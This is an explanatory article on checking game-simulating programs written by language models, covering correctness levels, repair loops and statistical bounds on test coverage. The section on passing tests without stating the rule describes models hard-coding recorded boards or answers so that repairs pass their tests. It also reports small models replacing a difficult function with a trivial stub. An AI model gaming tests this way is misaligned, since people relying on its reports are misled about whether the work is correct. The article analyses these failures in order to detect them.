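# Checking programs written by language models against rules and trajectories, so that planners can rely on them

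## What a generated program is, and what it can be correct about

A code world model is a program that simulates a game or other step-by-step task. It computes which actions are legal in a given situation, what each action leads to, what it earns, and when the task is over. Large language models can write these programs from a description of the rules and a few records of play. A separate search algorithm, the planner, then uses the program to try out actions before committing to one. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Merler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea for tasks with a single agent. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extended it to two-player games, including card games in which players cannot see each other's hands.

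The planner gets all its information about the task from the program while it searches, so errors in the program can lead to bad moves. "Correct" can mean several things here, and how much an error matters depends on which is meant.

### The task and the planner

A sequential decision task consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards and an end. In tic-tac-toe, a state is the contents of the nine squares and whose turn it is. An action places a mark on an empty square. A transition is one step, made up of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that follows. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the game ends when a player has three in a row or the board is full. A trajectory is the record of one whole game.

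A state is reachable if some sequence of legal actions leads to it from the start. In tic-tac-toe, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the nine squares with X, O or nothing, but most, such as a board with five Xs and no O, never arise in play. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, counted 5,478 reachable states.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the usual planner in this work, chooses a move by simulating many games from the current state. In each simulation it moves down through states that it has already visited, and in each of them it takes the legal action with the highest value of

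average score so far + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the state, n is the number that took this action there, and c is a constant. The first term favors actions that have gone well for the player to move, the second favors actions with few trials. When the simulation arrives at a new state, MCTS adds that state to its tree, typically finishes the game with random moves, and credits the result to every action along the path. After a fixed number of simulations, 1,000 per move in the experiments of Lehrach and colleagues, it settles on an action, commonly the one with the most visits. Each simulated step is a call to the model of the task. The real game comes in only once the planner has made its choice.

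### The program and the alternatives to it

Aguilar Martín requires five functions of a code world model. For tic-tac-toe they are short:

```python
LINES = ([(r, r + 1, r + 2) for r in (0, 3, 6)]      # rows
         + [(c, c + 3, c + 6) for c in (0, 1, 2)]    # columns
         + [(2, 4, 6), (0, 4, 8)])                   # diagonals

def initial_state():
    return {"board": [None] * 9, "current_player": 0}

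def legal_actions(state):
    if is_terminal(state):
        return []
    return [i for i in range(9) if state["board"][i] is None]

def apply_action(state, action):
    board = state["board"][:]                # copy, then change the copy
    board[action] = state["current_player"]
    return {"board": board, "current_player": 1 - state["current_player"]}

def winner(state):                           # helper
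    b = state["board"]
    for i, j, k in LINES:
        if b[i] is not None and b[i] == b[j] == b[k]:
            return b[i]
    return None

def is_terminal(state):
    return winner(state) is not None or None not in state["board"]

def returns(state):
    return {None: [0, 0], 0: [1, -1], 1: [-1, 1]}[winner(state)]
```

The copy in `apply_action` matters because the planner returns to the old state to try other moves. Games with hidden cards also need functions that work out what a player can see and what the hidden cards might be.

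The simplest alternative is to let the language model play. At each turn the agent sends it the rules, some example games and the history so far, and asks for the best next action. Nothing in this loop lists the legal moves, and any looking ahead happens inside the language model's reasoning. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, play this way against MCTS with a generated program. In tic-tac-toe Gemini drew 195 of 200 games. In generalized chess, a game on a five-by-five board that the researchers invented for the test, it lost all 200, 189 of them by forfeit because it failed to supply a legal move. The arena did not show players the legal moves, so this was a hard test of rule-following. Newer models would probably forfeit less often, but the loop would still not check whether their moves were legal.

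A language model can also simulate the game rather than play it, by predicting the next state whenever the planner needs one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, distinguishes this arrangement from one in which the language model only writes the code that computes the next state. The survey cites single-step accuracies of about 99% for models trained to predict the next state in structured text environments. If errors were independent, a 50-step run would be free of them only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Code gives the same output for the same input and enforces its constraints at every step, provided that the task has precise rules. Dainese and colleagues add that code is fast and that people can interpret its behavior, but they also note that code alone often fails to cover everything that can happen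 in an environment.

A wrong line of code produces the same wrong answer each time the same state comes up. This makes the error easier to find and fix, but it also means that running more simulations will not average it out.

### The condition in the claim

Lehrach and colleagues list verifiability first among the advantages of their method. They write that the generated program serves as a "formal specification of the game's rules", which lets a planner list the legal moves and choose only from them, "contingent on the correctness of the synthesized model".

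That condition matters a great deal, because a planner avoids illegal moves only in the sense that it never plays a move that `legal_actions` leaves out. If the function wrongly includes a move, the planner may well play it. The term "specification" also needs care. A specification is a precise statement of how something must behave, against which other things are checked. The generated Python program is precise, and anyone can read and run it, but a language model wrote it, so it can contain the model's misunderstandings.

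The condition failed for gin rummy, a card game with an intricate scoring phase. Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs passed only about three quarters of the tests on unseen play, even after 500 calls to the language model for repairs. The planner using these programs forfeited 94% of its games against a reference agent that planned with the true game code. The same setup beat Gemini as a player by a wide margin, but it did so because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of those games, so the wins were poor evidence that the programs were correct.

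### Verification and validation

Engineers who build simulations distinguish verification, which is checking whether a program meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification describes the real task. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", and the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats both questions. The US Department of Defense's 2009 definitions, as given in *Model Verification and Validation Methods*, define validity relative to the model's intended uses. A code world model is intended for choosing actions, so the quality of the planner's choices is part of validation.

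Suppose someone gives a language model rules for tic-tac-toe that omit diagonal wins. A program that ignores diagonals then passes verification, because it follows the rules it was given, but fails validation, because those rules don't describe tic-tac-toe. The fix is to correct the rules. If the rules include diagonals and the code omits one, the program fails verification, and the code has to change instead.

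Papers on code world models use "verification" and "validation" more loosely than engineers do. In Aguilar Martín's title, "verified" means that the program matched a sample of recorded play. Engineers would call this something closer to partial validation, because the recordings come from the real game and not from a statement of its rules.

### Five levels of correctness

A program can also be only partly correct. The last three failures in the table below all come from one bug. The programmer left the diagonal (2,4,6) out of `LINES`.

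| Level | What holds | A failure in tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The program runs | Every function returns a value of the right type and does not crash | `legal_actions` stops with an error when the board is full |
| 2. It keeps its invariants | Conditions that must hold in every reachable state do hold | `apply_action` never changes the player, so two moves leave two Xs and no O |
| 3. It reproduces recorded trajectories | The program's output matches every recorded transition | In a recorded game O wins on the missing diagonal, and the program lets play continue |
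| 4. It agrees with the true task in every reachable state | No reachable state exists in which the two differ | No recorded game ended on the missing diagonal, so every recording matches and the bug remains |
| 5. It is good enough for the planner's decisions | The planner chooses as well with the program as it would with the true task | O has two marks on the missing diagonal, and the planner leaves the third square open and loses |

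The lower levels are much easier to reach. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes tiers of tests that roughly correspond to the first three levels. The first tier checks that the code compiles and has the required functions. The second plays 100 random games and checks for crashes and broken invariants, such as an unfinished game with no legal action. The third replays about five short scenarios per game, which a language model wrote from the rules. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote 25 programs for each of seven games, with one attempt at each program and no repairs. On average, the programs passed 98% of the tests in the first tier, 85% in the second and 34% in the third. For gin rummy, the figures were 100%, 80% and 0%.

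Those numbers come from an old model and don't indicate what current ones can do. The steep drop still shows that a program can meet every general standard and implement the wrong game. Errors in the scenarios may account for some of the drop, since Serapio and colleagues concede that the scenarios are not guaranteed to be correct. They also concede that a program may pass all their tests and still contain bugs that harm the planner.

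The fourth level implies the third. Every state in an accurate recording of real play is reachable, because legal actions led to it, so a program that agrees with the true task in all reachable states also agrees with it on all recorded transitions. The fourth level is also enough for the fifth. A search that starts from a reachable state and takes only legal actions never leaves the reachable states, so the program gives the same answers as the true task, and any remaining weakness comes from the planner.

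The fifth level does not require full agreement, though. Aguilar Martín compared a generated tic-tac-toe program with the true game in all 5,478 reachable states and across all 16,167 transitions. Everything the planner uses was correct. In all 880 mismatches, `legal_actions` still listed the empty squares after the game had ended. MCTS never calls `legal_actions` in a finished game, so the mistake could not affect a decision. The same program would lose marks in the second tier of Serapio and colleagues, where a finished game must have no legal actions.

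A program can also reach the fifth level without a high score on the third. A program that stored marks as "X" and "O" where the recordings have "x" and "o" would fail every comparison of boards, but it would play perfectly with a trivial translation of the moves. In Aguilar Martín's work on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, one generated program stored the second player's card in a different position from the reference implementation, the trusted program that defined the true game. The generated program matched only half of the reference's observations, but it scored 0.470 per game against the reference, the same as the reference scored against itself.

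A program can score perfectly on the third level and still fail on the fifth. In the same study, GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for a variant of the five-by-five chess game from rules that omitted a tiebreak, which gives the win to the side with more pieces when a game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive. Nine of the twenty programs matched every recorded transition, and in all nine cases the tiebreak had not decided any recorded game. With a draw counted as half a win, planners using these nine programs scored 0.345 per game against a planner with the true rules, compared with 0.499 when both sides had the true rules. The code was reasonably faithful to the text GPT-5.4-mini had received, so the main failure was in validation.

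### Two sources of evidence

Code world models are usually written and checked using a natural-language description of the rules and some recorded trajectories. In Lehrach and colleagues' experiments, the recordings amounted to five games.

Written rules are general. The phrase "three in a row, horizontally, vertically or diagonally" covers all eight winning lines in every state, including states that no recording contains. But a computer cannot run the phrase, so a person or machine has to interpret it before comparing a program with it, and may misread it. Written rules also don't specify how a program should represent a state, and they can be badly incomplete. The text that Lehrach and colleagues supplied for Bargaining, a game in which two players divide a pool of items, is mostly general advice on haggling, such as opening with an anchor and being ready to walk away. It omits the three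 kinds of item and the limit of ten turns, after which both players get nothing. The generated program includes both, so the language model must have taken them from the recorded games or from its training data.

Recordings give exact values that a written description of the rules lacks, down to the storage of the board as a flat list of nine entries, and a computer can compare them with the program's output automatically. Since they come from the real task, they can also expose mistakes in the written rules. But their coverage is limited. A list of only the moves that players made shows some legal moves but doesn't show which moves are forbidden, so Lehrach and colleagues also recorded the full set of legal actions at each step.

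No such addition helps with a rule that never took effect in the recorded games. Aguilar Martín proves that if two programs differ only in whether they include such a rule, any score that depends only on their outputs on the recorded transitions must be the same for both, because those outputs are identical. A reason to prefer the right program then has to come from the written rules or from the language model's prior knowledge.

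## Writing the program and repairing it until the tests pass

Lehrach and colleagues have a language model write a program from the rules, then repair it in a loop wherever it disagrees with the recorded games. The loop ends when the program matches every recording or when the language model reaches its limit on calls. Aguilar Martín uses the same loop with at most five rounds of repair.

### From five games to a set of tests

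The system first runs five complete games in the real environment, with every player moving at random. At each step it records the state, what the players can observe, the legal actions, the action taken and the rewards.

The prompt contains the rules, a list of functions to write and a sample of tests. The functions follow the conventions of OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games on which the real environments in these experiments are also built. They return the next state, the legal actions, the rewards, the observations and the player to move, which is coded as −1 for chance and −4 for a finished game. Dice rolls and card deals count as actions of the chance player, so every function is deterministic, and a test that replays a recorded roll has exactly one correct result.

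The system turns each recorded transition into unit tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls a function with a known input and compares the output with a known answer. The tests cover the new state, the observations, the rewards and the legal actions, and they also fail if the program crashes. For the tic-tac-toe program shown earlier, the test for the last move of one game could look like this:

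```python
def test_last_move(self):
    state = {"board": [0, 0, 1, None, 1, None, None, None, 0],
             "current_player": 1}
    self.assertEqual(legal_actions(state), [3, 5, 6, 7])
    new_state = apply_action(state, 6)
    self.assertEqual(new_state["board"], [0, 0, 1, None, 1, None, 1, None, 0])
    self.assertEqual(returns(new_state), [-1, 1])     # player 1 has won
    self.assertTrue(is_terminal(new_state))
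```

If `LINES` lacks the diagonal (2,4,6), the first two comparisons pass and the third fails with the message "Lists differ: [0, 0] != [-1, 1]". The system puts this error trace into the next prompt as a comment on the failed test, adds the current program, and asks for a corrected version.

The first prompt shows five tests of each type, and a repair prompt shows one failed test of each type. The system still runs every new program against all the tests, and the share that pass is the training transition accuracy. Repair stops when this accuracy reaches 1.0 or after 500 attempts. Gin rummy reached the 500-attempt limit.

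### One conversation or a tree of programs

Lehrach and colleagues tried two ways to organize the repairs. One is a single conversation in which each new error trace is added at the end and the language model responds with a new program. The model has its earlier attempts in context, but a poor early choice, such as a clumsy way to store the board, may carry over into every later version.

The other way to repair programs is to keep many of them in a tree, where the first program is the root and each repair adds a branch. For each call to the language model, the system picks one program and sends it in a fresh prompt with one of its error traces. If a series of repairs fails, the search can go back to an earlier program.

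The system then has to decide which program to repair next. The one that passes the most tests looks closest to finished, but the language model may already have failed to fix it several times. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024) treat this choice as a bandit problem in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*. In a bandit problem, a gambler must decide how often to play each of several slot machines with unknown odds. Here each program is a machine, and playing it means asking the language model for one repair. A play wins only if the repaired program passes every test. Each repair also produces another program, which adds a machine to choose from.

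REx uses Thompson sampling to choose which program to repair next. For each program, it keeps a probability distribution over the chance that the next repair will succeed. It draws one random number from each distribution and repairs the program with the highest number. A program with a high pass rate is usually chosen, but the others always have some chance.

The distributions are Beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1 and have two positive parameters, α and β. The mean is α / (α + β), and a larger sum makes the distribution narrower. REx sets

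α = 1 + C × h  
β = 1 + C × (1 − h) + N

where h is the program's pass rate, N is the number of failed repairs of that program, and C controls how much the pass rate matters. Lehrach and colleagues use C = 5.

Their appendix gives a different formula for the starting value of β, 1 + (1 − C) × h. With C = 5 this is 1 − 4h, which is zero or negative for any program that passes at least a quarter of its tests, but a Beta distribution requires a positive β. The formula must be a misprint of the one in the REx paper, which matches that paper's code. The REx paper's formula for the mean also contains an error. Its denominator is given as 2 + 2C + N, but it should be α + β, which equals 2 + C + N.

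Suppose the tree holds two programs that the system has not yet tried to repair, with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.6. The stronger one gets Beta(5.5, 1.5), with a mean of 0.79, and the weaker one gets Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.57. If the draws are 0.70 and 0.74, the system repairs the weaker program. This happens about 17% of the time at first, and more often as repairs of the stronger program fail:

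| Failed repairs of the stronger program | Its distribution | Its mean | Chance of repairing the weaker program next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(5.5, 1.5) | 0.79 | 17% |
| 1 | Beta(5.5, 2.5) | 0.69 | 31% |
| 2 | Beta(5.5, 3.5) | 0.61 | 44% |
| 3 | Beta(5.5, 4.5) | 0.55 | 54% |

In a real search, the three failed repairs would also have added competing programs to the tree. A repair counts as a failure if the new program fails any test, even if it passes more tests than the old one. The search then uses the improved program's own, higher pass rate when comparing it with the others. The means serve only to rank the candidates. They are not realistic forecasts, since few programs have a 79% chance of passing every test after one more repair.

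Tang and colleagues compared REx with three simpler strategies, such as always repairing the best program so far. With GPT-4, REx needed about half as many calls on hard competition problems, but it had no advantage on introductory ones. Given enough calls, it solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives.

The pass rate is also a crude guide to how much work remains. A program that never switches players fails on nearly every transition, even though changing one line would fix it. *Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict, from the test output and the proposed edits, how many repairs each edit is from a fix. On 982 unseen programming problems, this method needed an average of 11.5 revisions to find a fix, compared with 14.6 for the best existing method and 16.5 for random choice. With eleven other language models doing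 the repairs and a limit of 16 revisions, it solved 84.8% of problems and REx solved 83.8%, so the search strategy made little difference there. *From Search to Policy* (2026) uses the tree only during training, when Thompson sampling generates varied repair attempts for a language model to learn from.

### Accuracy on five games with nothing hidden

After the repairs, Lehrach and colleagues measured accuracy twice more. The held-out test used 10,000 transitions from 100 new games, in which each player was either a random player or MCTS with the true game code. The online test used the transitions from matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote the programs.

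In all five games in which players can see everything, training and online accuracy were 1.00000 with both repair methods. The table gives the held-out accuracy and the average number of calls.

| Game | Held-out accuracy, tree | Calls, tree | Held-out accuracy, conversation | Calls, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 1.00000 | 2.0 | 1.00000 | 2.0 |
| Connect Four | 1.00000 | 2.0 | 1.00000 | 3.2 |
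| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 1.00000 | 2.4 | 1.00000 | 2.4 |
| Generalized chess | 1.00000 | 5.2 | 1.00000 | 4.2 |
| Backgammon | 0.99932 | 16.8 | 0.99944 | 13.2 |

The numbers Lehrach and colleagues report don't support their claim that tree search is better in both accuracy and calls. The conversation did slightly better on backgammon, needed fewer calls there and in generalized chess, and needed more only in Connect Four. This fits the finding that REx helps little on easy problems. They chose tree search for their other experiments because it can backtrack, which they expected to help in harder games. That is plausible, but they report card-game results only for tree search, so the comparison is missing where it would matter most.

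They also conclude that the method can learn a correct program for all five games, but the evidence for backgammon is weaker than that. An accuracy of 0.99932 means about seven failures in 10,000 tests, so at least one program that had passed all its training tests contained an error. The perfect online score adds little evidence of correctness, because Gemini forfeited all 200 backgammon matches and the online test could only include moves made before the forfeits. Planners using the generated backgammon programs lost 185 of 200 games against a planner using the true code, though the experiment doesn't establish that the program errors caused the losses.

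The held-out test only measured how well the method worked. The system accepted programs based on their training accuracy, so a backgammon program with a known error could still be used in play.

### WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS

Two systems from 2024 developed the loop for single-agent tasks. They used weaker language models and sometimes a different criterion for a correct program.

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that is given a goal, such as "win the game", but no rules. The agent acts, stores each transition, and has GPT-4 write a program that explains the stored transitions. Thompson sampling chooses which version of the program to repair. The program must reproduce every stored transition, including the reward and whether the episode ended. It must also be optimistic, meaning that under the program some sequence of actions leads from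 the start to a positive reward.

The second condition guides exploration, but an optimistic program can be false. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key, and the agent has never found the key. GPT-4 may then write a program in which touching the key earns a reward. The agent goes to the key and gets no reward, and the new recording forces a correction. After 50 repairs, WorldCoder uses the best program found so far, even if it still contradicts some recordings.

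After 50 actions in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder had a working program that also handled levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needed over a million steps for levels with two boxes. Writing the program took about 400,000 tokens, which cost $15 at the time. Tang and colleagues note that GPT-4 "almost surely" learned so fast because it already knew Sokoban. Even with that knowledge, GPT-4 solved only 15% of basic levels when it chose the moves itself.

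*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* introduced GIF-MCTS, short for Generate, Improve and Fix with Monte Carlo Tree Search. It uses MCTS to search over programs, and each move asks the language model to continue a partial program, improve one that predicted a transition wrongly, or fix one that crashed. A crashed program would normally score zero and drop out of the search. GIF-MCTS gives it a temporary score and up to three attempts at a fix, so that a program with sound logic isn't discarded because of a trivial bug.

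Dainese and colleagues count a program as correct if it reproduces all recorded transitions, which many of the programs they tested did not. Their accuracy score gives equal weight to predicting the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends. They tested the method on 18 control tasks, most with ten recorded trajectories. With ten calls to GPT-4 Turbo, its average accuracy was 0.91 on tasks with a fixed list of actions and 0.40 on tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling the joints of a simulated robot. Their own version of WorldCoder reached 0.87 and 0.24.

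They also measured how well a planner did with each program, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the same planner with the real environment. GIF-MCTS scored 0.81 on the tasks with a fixed list of actions and 0.26 on the continuous ones, both lower than its accuracy. The researchers say this is often because programs mispredict the states that end an episode. These states are rare in the recordings, especially those that end an episode in success, so mispredicting them lowers accuracy only slightly but can keep the planner from finding the reward.

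In a grid game called Read to Fight Monsters, GIF-MCTS wrote a perfect program with 50 calls to GPT-4 Turbo, and the planner did as well with that program as with the real game. WorldCoder's program reached an accuracy of 0.64, and the planner that used it did no better than random play.

### The model that writes the code

The same loop can succeed or fail depending on the language model. Aguilar Martín gave two OpenAI models the rules of the five-by-five chess game, 40 random games and up to five rounds of repair. GPT-5.4 mini produced a program that passed all tests in four of five runs. The smaller GPT-5 nano never did. The two models belong to different generations, so size may not fully explain the difference.

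GPT-5 nano could write code for other games, and passed in all five runs of both generalized tic-tac-toe and Trike, a board game from 2020. Aguilar Martín attributes its failure in chess to the way the recordings encode a move, as 25 times the number of the starting square plus the number of the target square. When a model fails in this way, users should try a simpler encoding before concluding that the rules are too hard for it.

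To avoid needing a large model or repairs, Serapio and colleagues tried to train a small model to write the programs. They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, and trained it on prompts and finished programs for 23 games. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the model a higher reward when its programs passed more tests. They held out seven other games for testing.

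The small model's average score across all tests rose from 47.3% to 53.2%, and its score on the tests of whether a program follows the rules of its game rose from 8.5% to 14.4%. GPT-4o, with no special training, scored 66.7% and 33.8% on the same measures. The small model mostly improved at writing code that runs and has the right functions, and it remained far from usable on new games.

Training on finished programs also hurt performance on gin rummy, where the share of basic code checks passed fell from 49.7% to 31.4%. The model forced the game into code patterns learned from the training examples and produced syntax errors. Reinforcement learning then raised the share to 67.4%, but no gin rummy program from the fully trained model passed any test of the rules.

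### Passing the tests without stating the rule

Take the tic-tac-toe program without the diagonal (2,4,6) and the failed test from above. The proper repair adds the diagonal to `LINES`. This one also makes the test pass:

```python
def winner(state):
    b = state["board"]
    if b == [0, 0, 1, None, 1, None, 1, None, 0]:
        return 1                        # special case for one recorded game
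    for i, j, k in LINES:               # the diagonal is still missing
        if b[i] is not None and b[i] == b[j] == b[k]:
            return b[i]
    return None
```

There are 20 boards on which O can complete this diagonal with its third mark, and the special case covers one of them. If no other recorded game ended on the diagonal, both repairs give a transition accuracy of 1.0.

In the extreme, a program could be just a table of recorded transitions. Five games of tic-tac-toe contain at most 45 transitions, and the error traces make such a table easier to write because they contain the expected answers. When Dainese and colleagues tested GIF-MCTS on ordinary programming problems, they likewise saw that a model could memorize the answers and return them. They therefore took the examples in the repair prompts from only half of the tests but scored each program on all of them, so memorized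 answers alone could not earn a full score.

Lehrach and colleagues' settings offer some protection against special cases in long games. A new program becomes a candidate for further repair only if its pass rate rises by at least 0.01, and a special case that fixes one test out of several hundred raises it by less than that.

A held-out test exposes most special cases, because a stored board is useless in a game that took a different course. The perfect held-out scores for four of the five games above are good evidence that those programs contain general rules. If the language model uses failures from the held-out test to repair a program, those games become training data and a fresh set must replace them. Aguilar Martín used no held-out test when accepting programs, so the same 40 games guided the repairs and decided whether the program passed. A held-out test also can't catch errors in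 a rule that never comes up in either set of games.

Reading the code can help there. To find out whether programs had learned the tiebreak in the chess variant, Aguilar Martín checked whether the code contained a branch for it and then compared the results of play. A reader can check a whole rulebook the same way, by looking for the lines that implement each rule. This shows which rules are missing. It also turns up lines that match no rule, which need an explanation, especially if they contain complete boards or particular move numbers. When Serapio and colleagues read their small models' programs, they found some with comments saying that a function was too difficult, followed by a simplified version that returned the last action in the history.

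### Games that the model already knows

Both of Aguilar Martín's models wrote programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four that passed every test at the first attempt. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models were almost certainly recalling the rules. Such programs are probably correct, which is enough for someone who only wants to play those games. But the result is little evidence of whether the method can turn unfamiliar rules into code, and a success rate that includes famous games will overstate how well it does so.

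Aguilar Martín measured the effect of withholding the rules and supplying only recorded games. Programs for generalized tic-tac-toe still passed the tests in two of five runs, which Aguilar Martín attributes to recall. Programs for the chess variant and Trike never passed.

Asking a model what it knows is a less reliable check. When Aguilar Martín asked about the game Trike, the model declined to state the rules. Yet without the rules in the prompt, it wrote programs with specific but wrong mechanics, so it did have some mistaken idea of the game. When the prompt included the rules, nine of ten runs passed.

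Researchers therefore prefer games that the model cannot have seen. Dainese and colleagues used an unpublished version of Read to Fight Monsters, and Lehrach and colleagues invented four games, including generalized tic-tac-toe and generalized chess. Such games lose their value once they are public. The rules of generalized chess appeared online in October 2025, shortly after GPT-5.4's training data ended, so models with more recent training data may already know them.

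## How many trajectories a test needs, and what a pass shows

A test on recorded games can expose an error only if at least one of the games triggers it. For random games, the chance of this is easy to calculate. A similar calculation shows how much error could remain in a program with a perfect score, but only if the program was final before the test games were drawn.

### The chance that every game misses a rule

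The rarity of a rule, r, is the probability that it takes effect in one randomly played game. One game misses the rule with probability 1 − r. If the games are independent, these probabilities multiply, and N games all miss the rule with probability

(1 − r)^N

Aguilar Martín found that the tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games in the chess variant with the tiebreak, a rate of r = 0.0253. The chance that the tiebreak decides none of 40 games is 0.9747⁴⁰, or about 36%. For a 95% chance of seeing the rule at least once, the number of games N must satisfy (1 − r)^N ≤ 0.05, which gives N ≈ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9747 ≈ 117. For small r, N is approximately 3/r.

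Aguilar Martín varied the rarity by changing the move limit at which the tiebreak applies. The last column follows from the formula.

| Move limit | Rarity | Chance that 40 games miss the rule | Games for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33.7% | under 0.01% | 8 |
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | 27 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 52 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 117 |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63% | about 260 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | about 450 |

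A rule's rarity should be the share of games in which the rule changes something that the test compares. In random play, 5.2% of games reached the 100-move limit, but in most of them the two sides had equal material, so a program without the tiebreak would still have given the right result. Using 5.2% as the rarity would put the chance of a miss at 12% instead of 36%.

Only new games add to N, so five rounds of repair on the same 40 games leave N at 40. Testing the program on 40 new games later raises N to 80, and the chance that the rule comes up in none of the 80, and so goes unnoticed, is 13%.

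A game usually has several rules, and the test should cover all of them. The chance of missing at least one rule is at most the sum of the chances of missing each one, whether or not the rules tend to come up together. For ten rules that each have a rarity of 0.0253, 207 games are enough for a 95% chance of covering every rule.

### What a perfect score on fresh games shows

The formula above works only if testers know which rule a program might get wrong and how rarely that rule applies. Testers usually don't know what a program gets wrong, but they can still calculate an upper limit on how often it goes wrong.

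Say that a game touches an error if the program's output differs from the truth at least once during the game. Let q be the unknown share of random games that touch an error. A program that was fixed before the test passes N fresh games with probability (1 − q)^N, which is at most e^(−qN). Now pick a small number d, such as 0.05. If q were larger than ln(1/d)/N, the program would have passed with a probability below d. So after a pass, with confidence 1 − d,

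q ≤ ln(1/d) / N

For 95% confidence, ln(1/d) is about 3, so a pass on 100 games gives a bound of 3%, and a pass on 8,000 games gives 0.04%. Lehrach and colleagues recorded five plays of each game, which would give a bound of 60% even if none of them had been used to write the program. Aguilar Martín states the result for inference functions, which compute what a player's hidden information could be, but the proof is the same for any part of the program. The proof doesn't require a count of the game's states, so it works for games of any size.

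A program that goes wrong in more than 3% of games has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 100 fresh games, which is what 95% confidence means here. If nearly all the candidates are that bad, bad programs may still make up more than 5% of those that pass.

A bound of 3% is also too loose to reliably catch a program that lacks the chess tiebreak. Such a program goes wrong in 2.5% of random games, so it would pass a test of 100 games about 8% of the time. A test of 300 games lowers the bound to 1%, and the program would pass it about once in 2,000 tries.

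The bound assumes that the test detects every error that comes up in a game. A test that compares boards but not lists of legal moves doesn't meet this condition. The bound also applies only to games drawn in the same way as the test games, and a planner's games can look very different from random ones.

### Why the unit is the game

Lehrach and colleagues tested on 10,000 held-out transitions from 100 games. Transitions from the same game are not independent, because each one starts where the previous one ended. The formula requires independent draws, so it does not justify the 0.03% bound that N = 10,000 would give.

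Suppose a card dealt at the start brings a special rule into play in one game out of 50, and the rule then affects every move. A program without the rule is wrong on about 2% of transitions. If the 10,000 transitions were independent, the chance that none of them showed the error would be about 10⁻⁸⁸. But they come from only 100 games, and there is a 13% chance that the special card appears in none of them.

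A perfect score on that test therefore supports a bound of 3% of games. *Prediction Limits and Koopman Closure of Geometry-Induced Soft State Abstractions* (2026), which derives similar bounds for other models, averages the errors within each trajectory and then counts trajectories. Longer games make a test more thorough because each one has more chances to run into an error, but they don't increase N.

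### Why games used for repair do not count

The bound depends on a bad program being unlikely to pass. With repair, this condition no longer holds, because the language model keeps changing the program until it passes, even if the final program is only a table of the recorded transitions.

In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) measured how often programs that pass on the runs used to repair them fail on fresh runs. Language models wrote the programs from descriptions of three simulated control tasks: a cart on a track with a wall, a pendulum with a stop, and an object that moves across a plane with sticky patches. Some descriptions left out the obstacle. The models repaired their programs on 40 random runs, and 650 programs ended with a perfect score on the runs used to repair them. Each of these was then tested on 40 fresh runs, and 40 of the 650 programs failed. All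 40 failing programs came from incomplete descriptions, and 39 of them failed only where a run hit the obstacle.

In 60 cases, no training run had hit the obstacle and the program did not contain it. The fresh test rejected 35 of these programs, and in each of those cases at least one fresh run had hit the obstacle. It accepted the other 25, for which no fresh run had hit it. The fresh test therefore worked as the formula assumes.

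A bound for programs repaired on the test games has to cover every program that the repairs could have produced. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits. Any one of them that goes wrong in more than a share ε of games passes N games with probability at most e^(−εN), so the chance that any such program passes is at most 2^(L+1) × e^(−εN). Setting this equal to d gives

ε = ((L + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / N

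A program of 10,000 bits has 1,250 characters, slightly more than the tic-tac-toe program shown earlier. For a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, it needs (10,001 × 0.693 + 3) / 0.01 games, or about 690,000. With fewer than about 6,900 games, the bound is above 100% and so is uninformative. A program fixed in advance needs 300 fresh games for the same 1% bound.

Some versions of this bound are tighter for some programs than for others. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses each program's own length instead of a common maximum. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) replaces length with improbability. Its bound is (ln(1/p) + ln(1/d)) / N, where p is the probability a language model gave the program. If p is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the program counts as 500 bits long, and a 1% bound takes about 35,000 games. The probability has to be fixed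 before the games are drawn, so it can't come from a prompt that contains them. When new games are easy to get, a held-out test is much simpler.

### What the recordings cannot decide

If no recorded game involves a rule, checking a program against the recordings can't show whether the program includes that rule. The chance of this is (1 − r)^N, where r is the chance that a game involves the rule and N is the number of recorded games. A better learning method does not lower it.

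Aguilar Martín showed this with the cart. On runs that never reached the wall, an ordinary linear regression learned the cart's motion to within a rounding error and passed the test, but it predicted that the cart would go through the wall. The language models' programs also left out the wall.

Only the written rules or prior knowledge can fill such a gap, and prior knowledge can be wrong. The pendulum had a single stop. Four programs modeled it correctly but added a second stop on the other side, where their recorded runs had never gone. Symmetry was a reasonable guess, though wrong here, and three of the four programs passed the fresh test.

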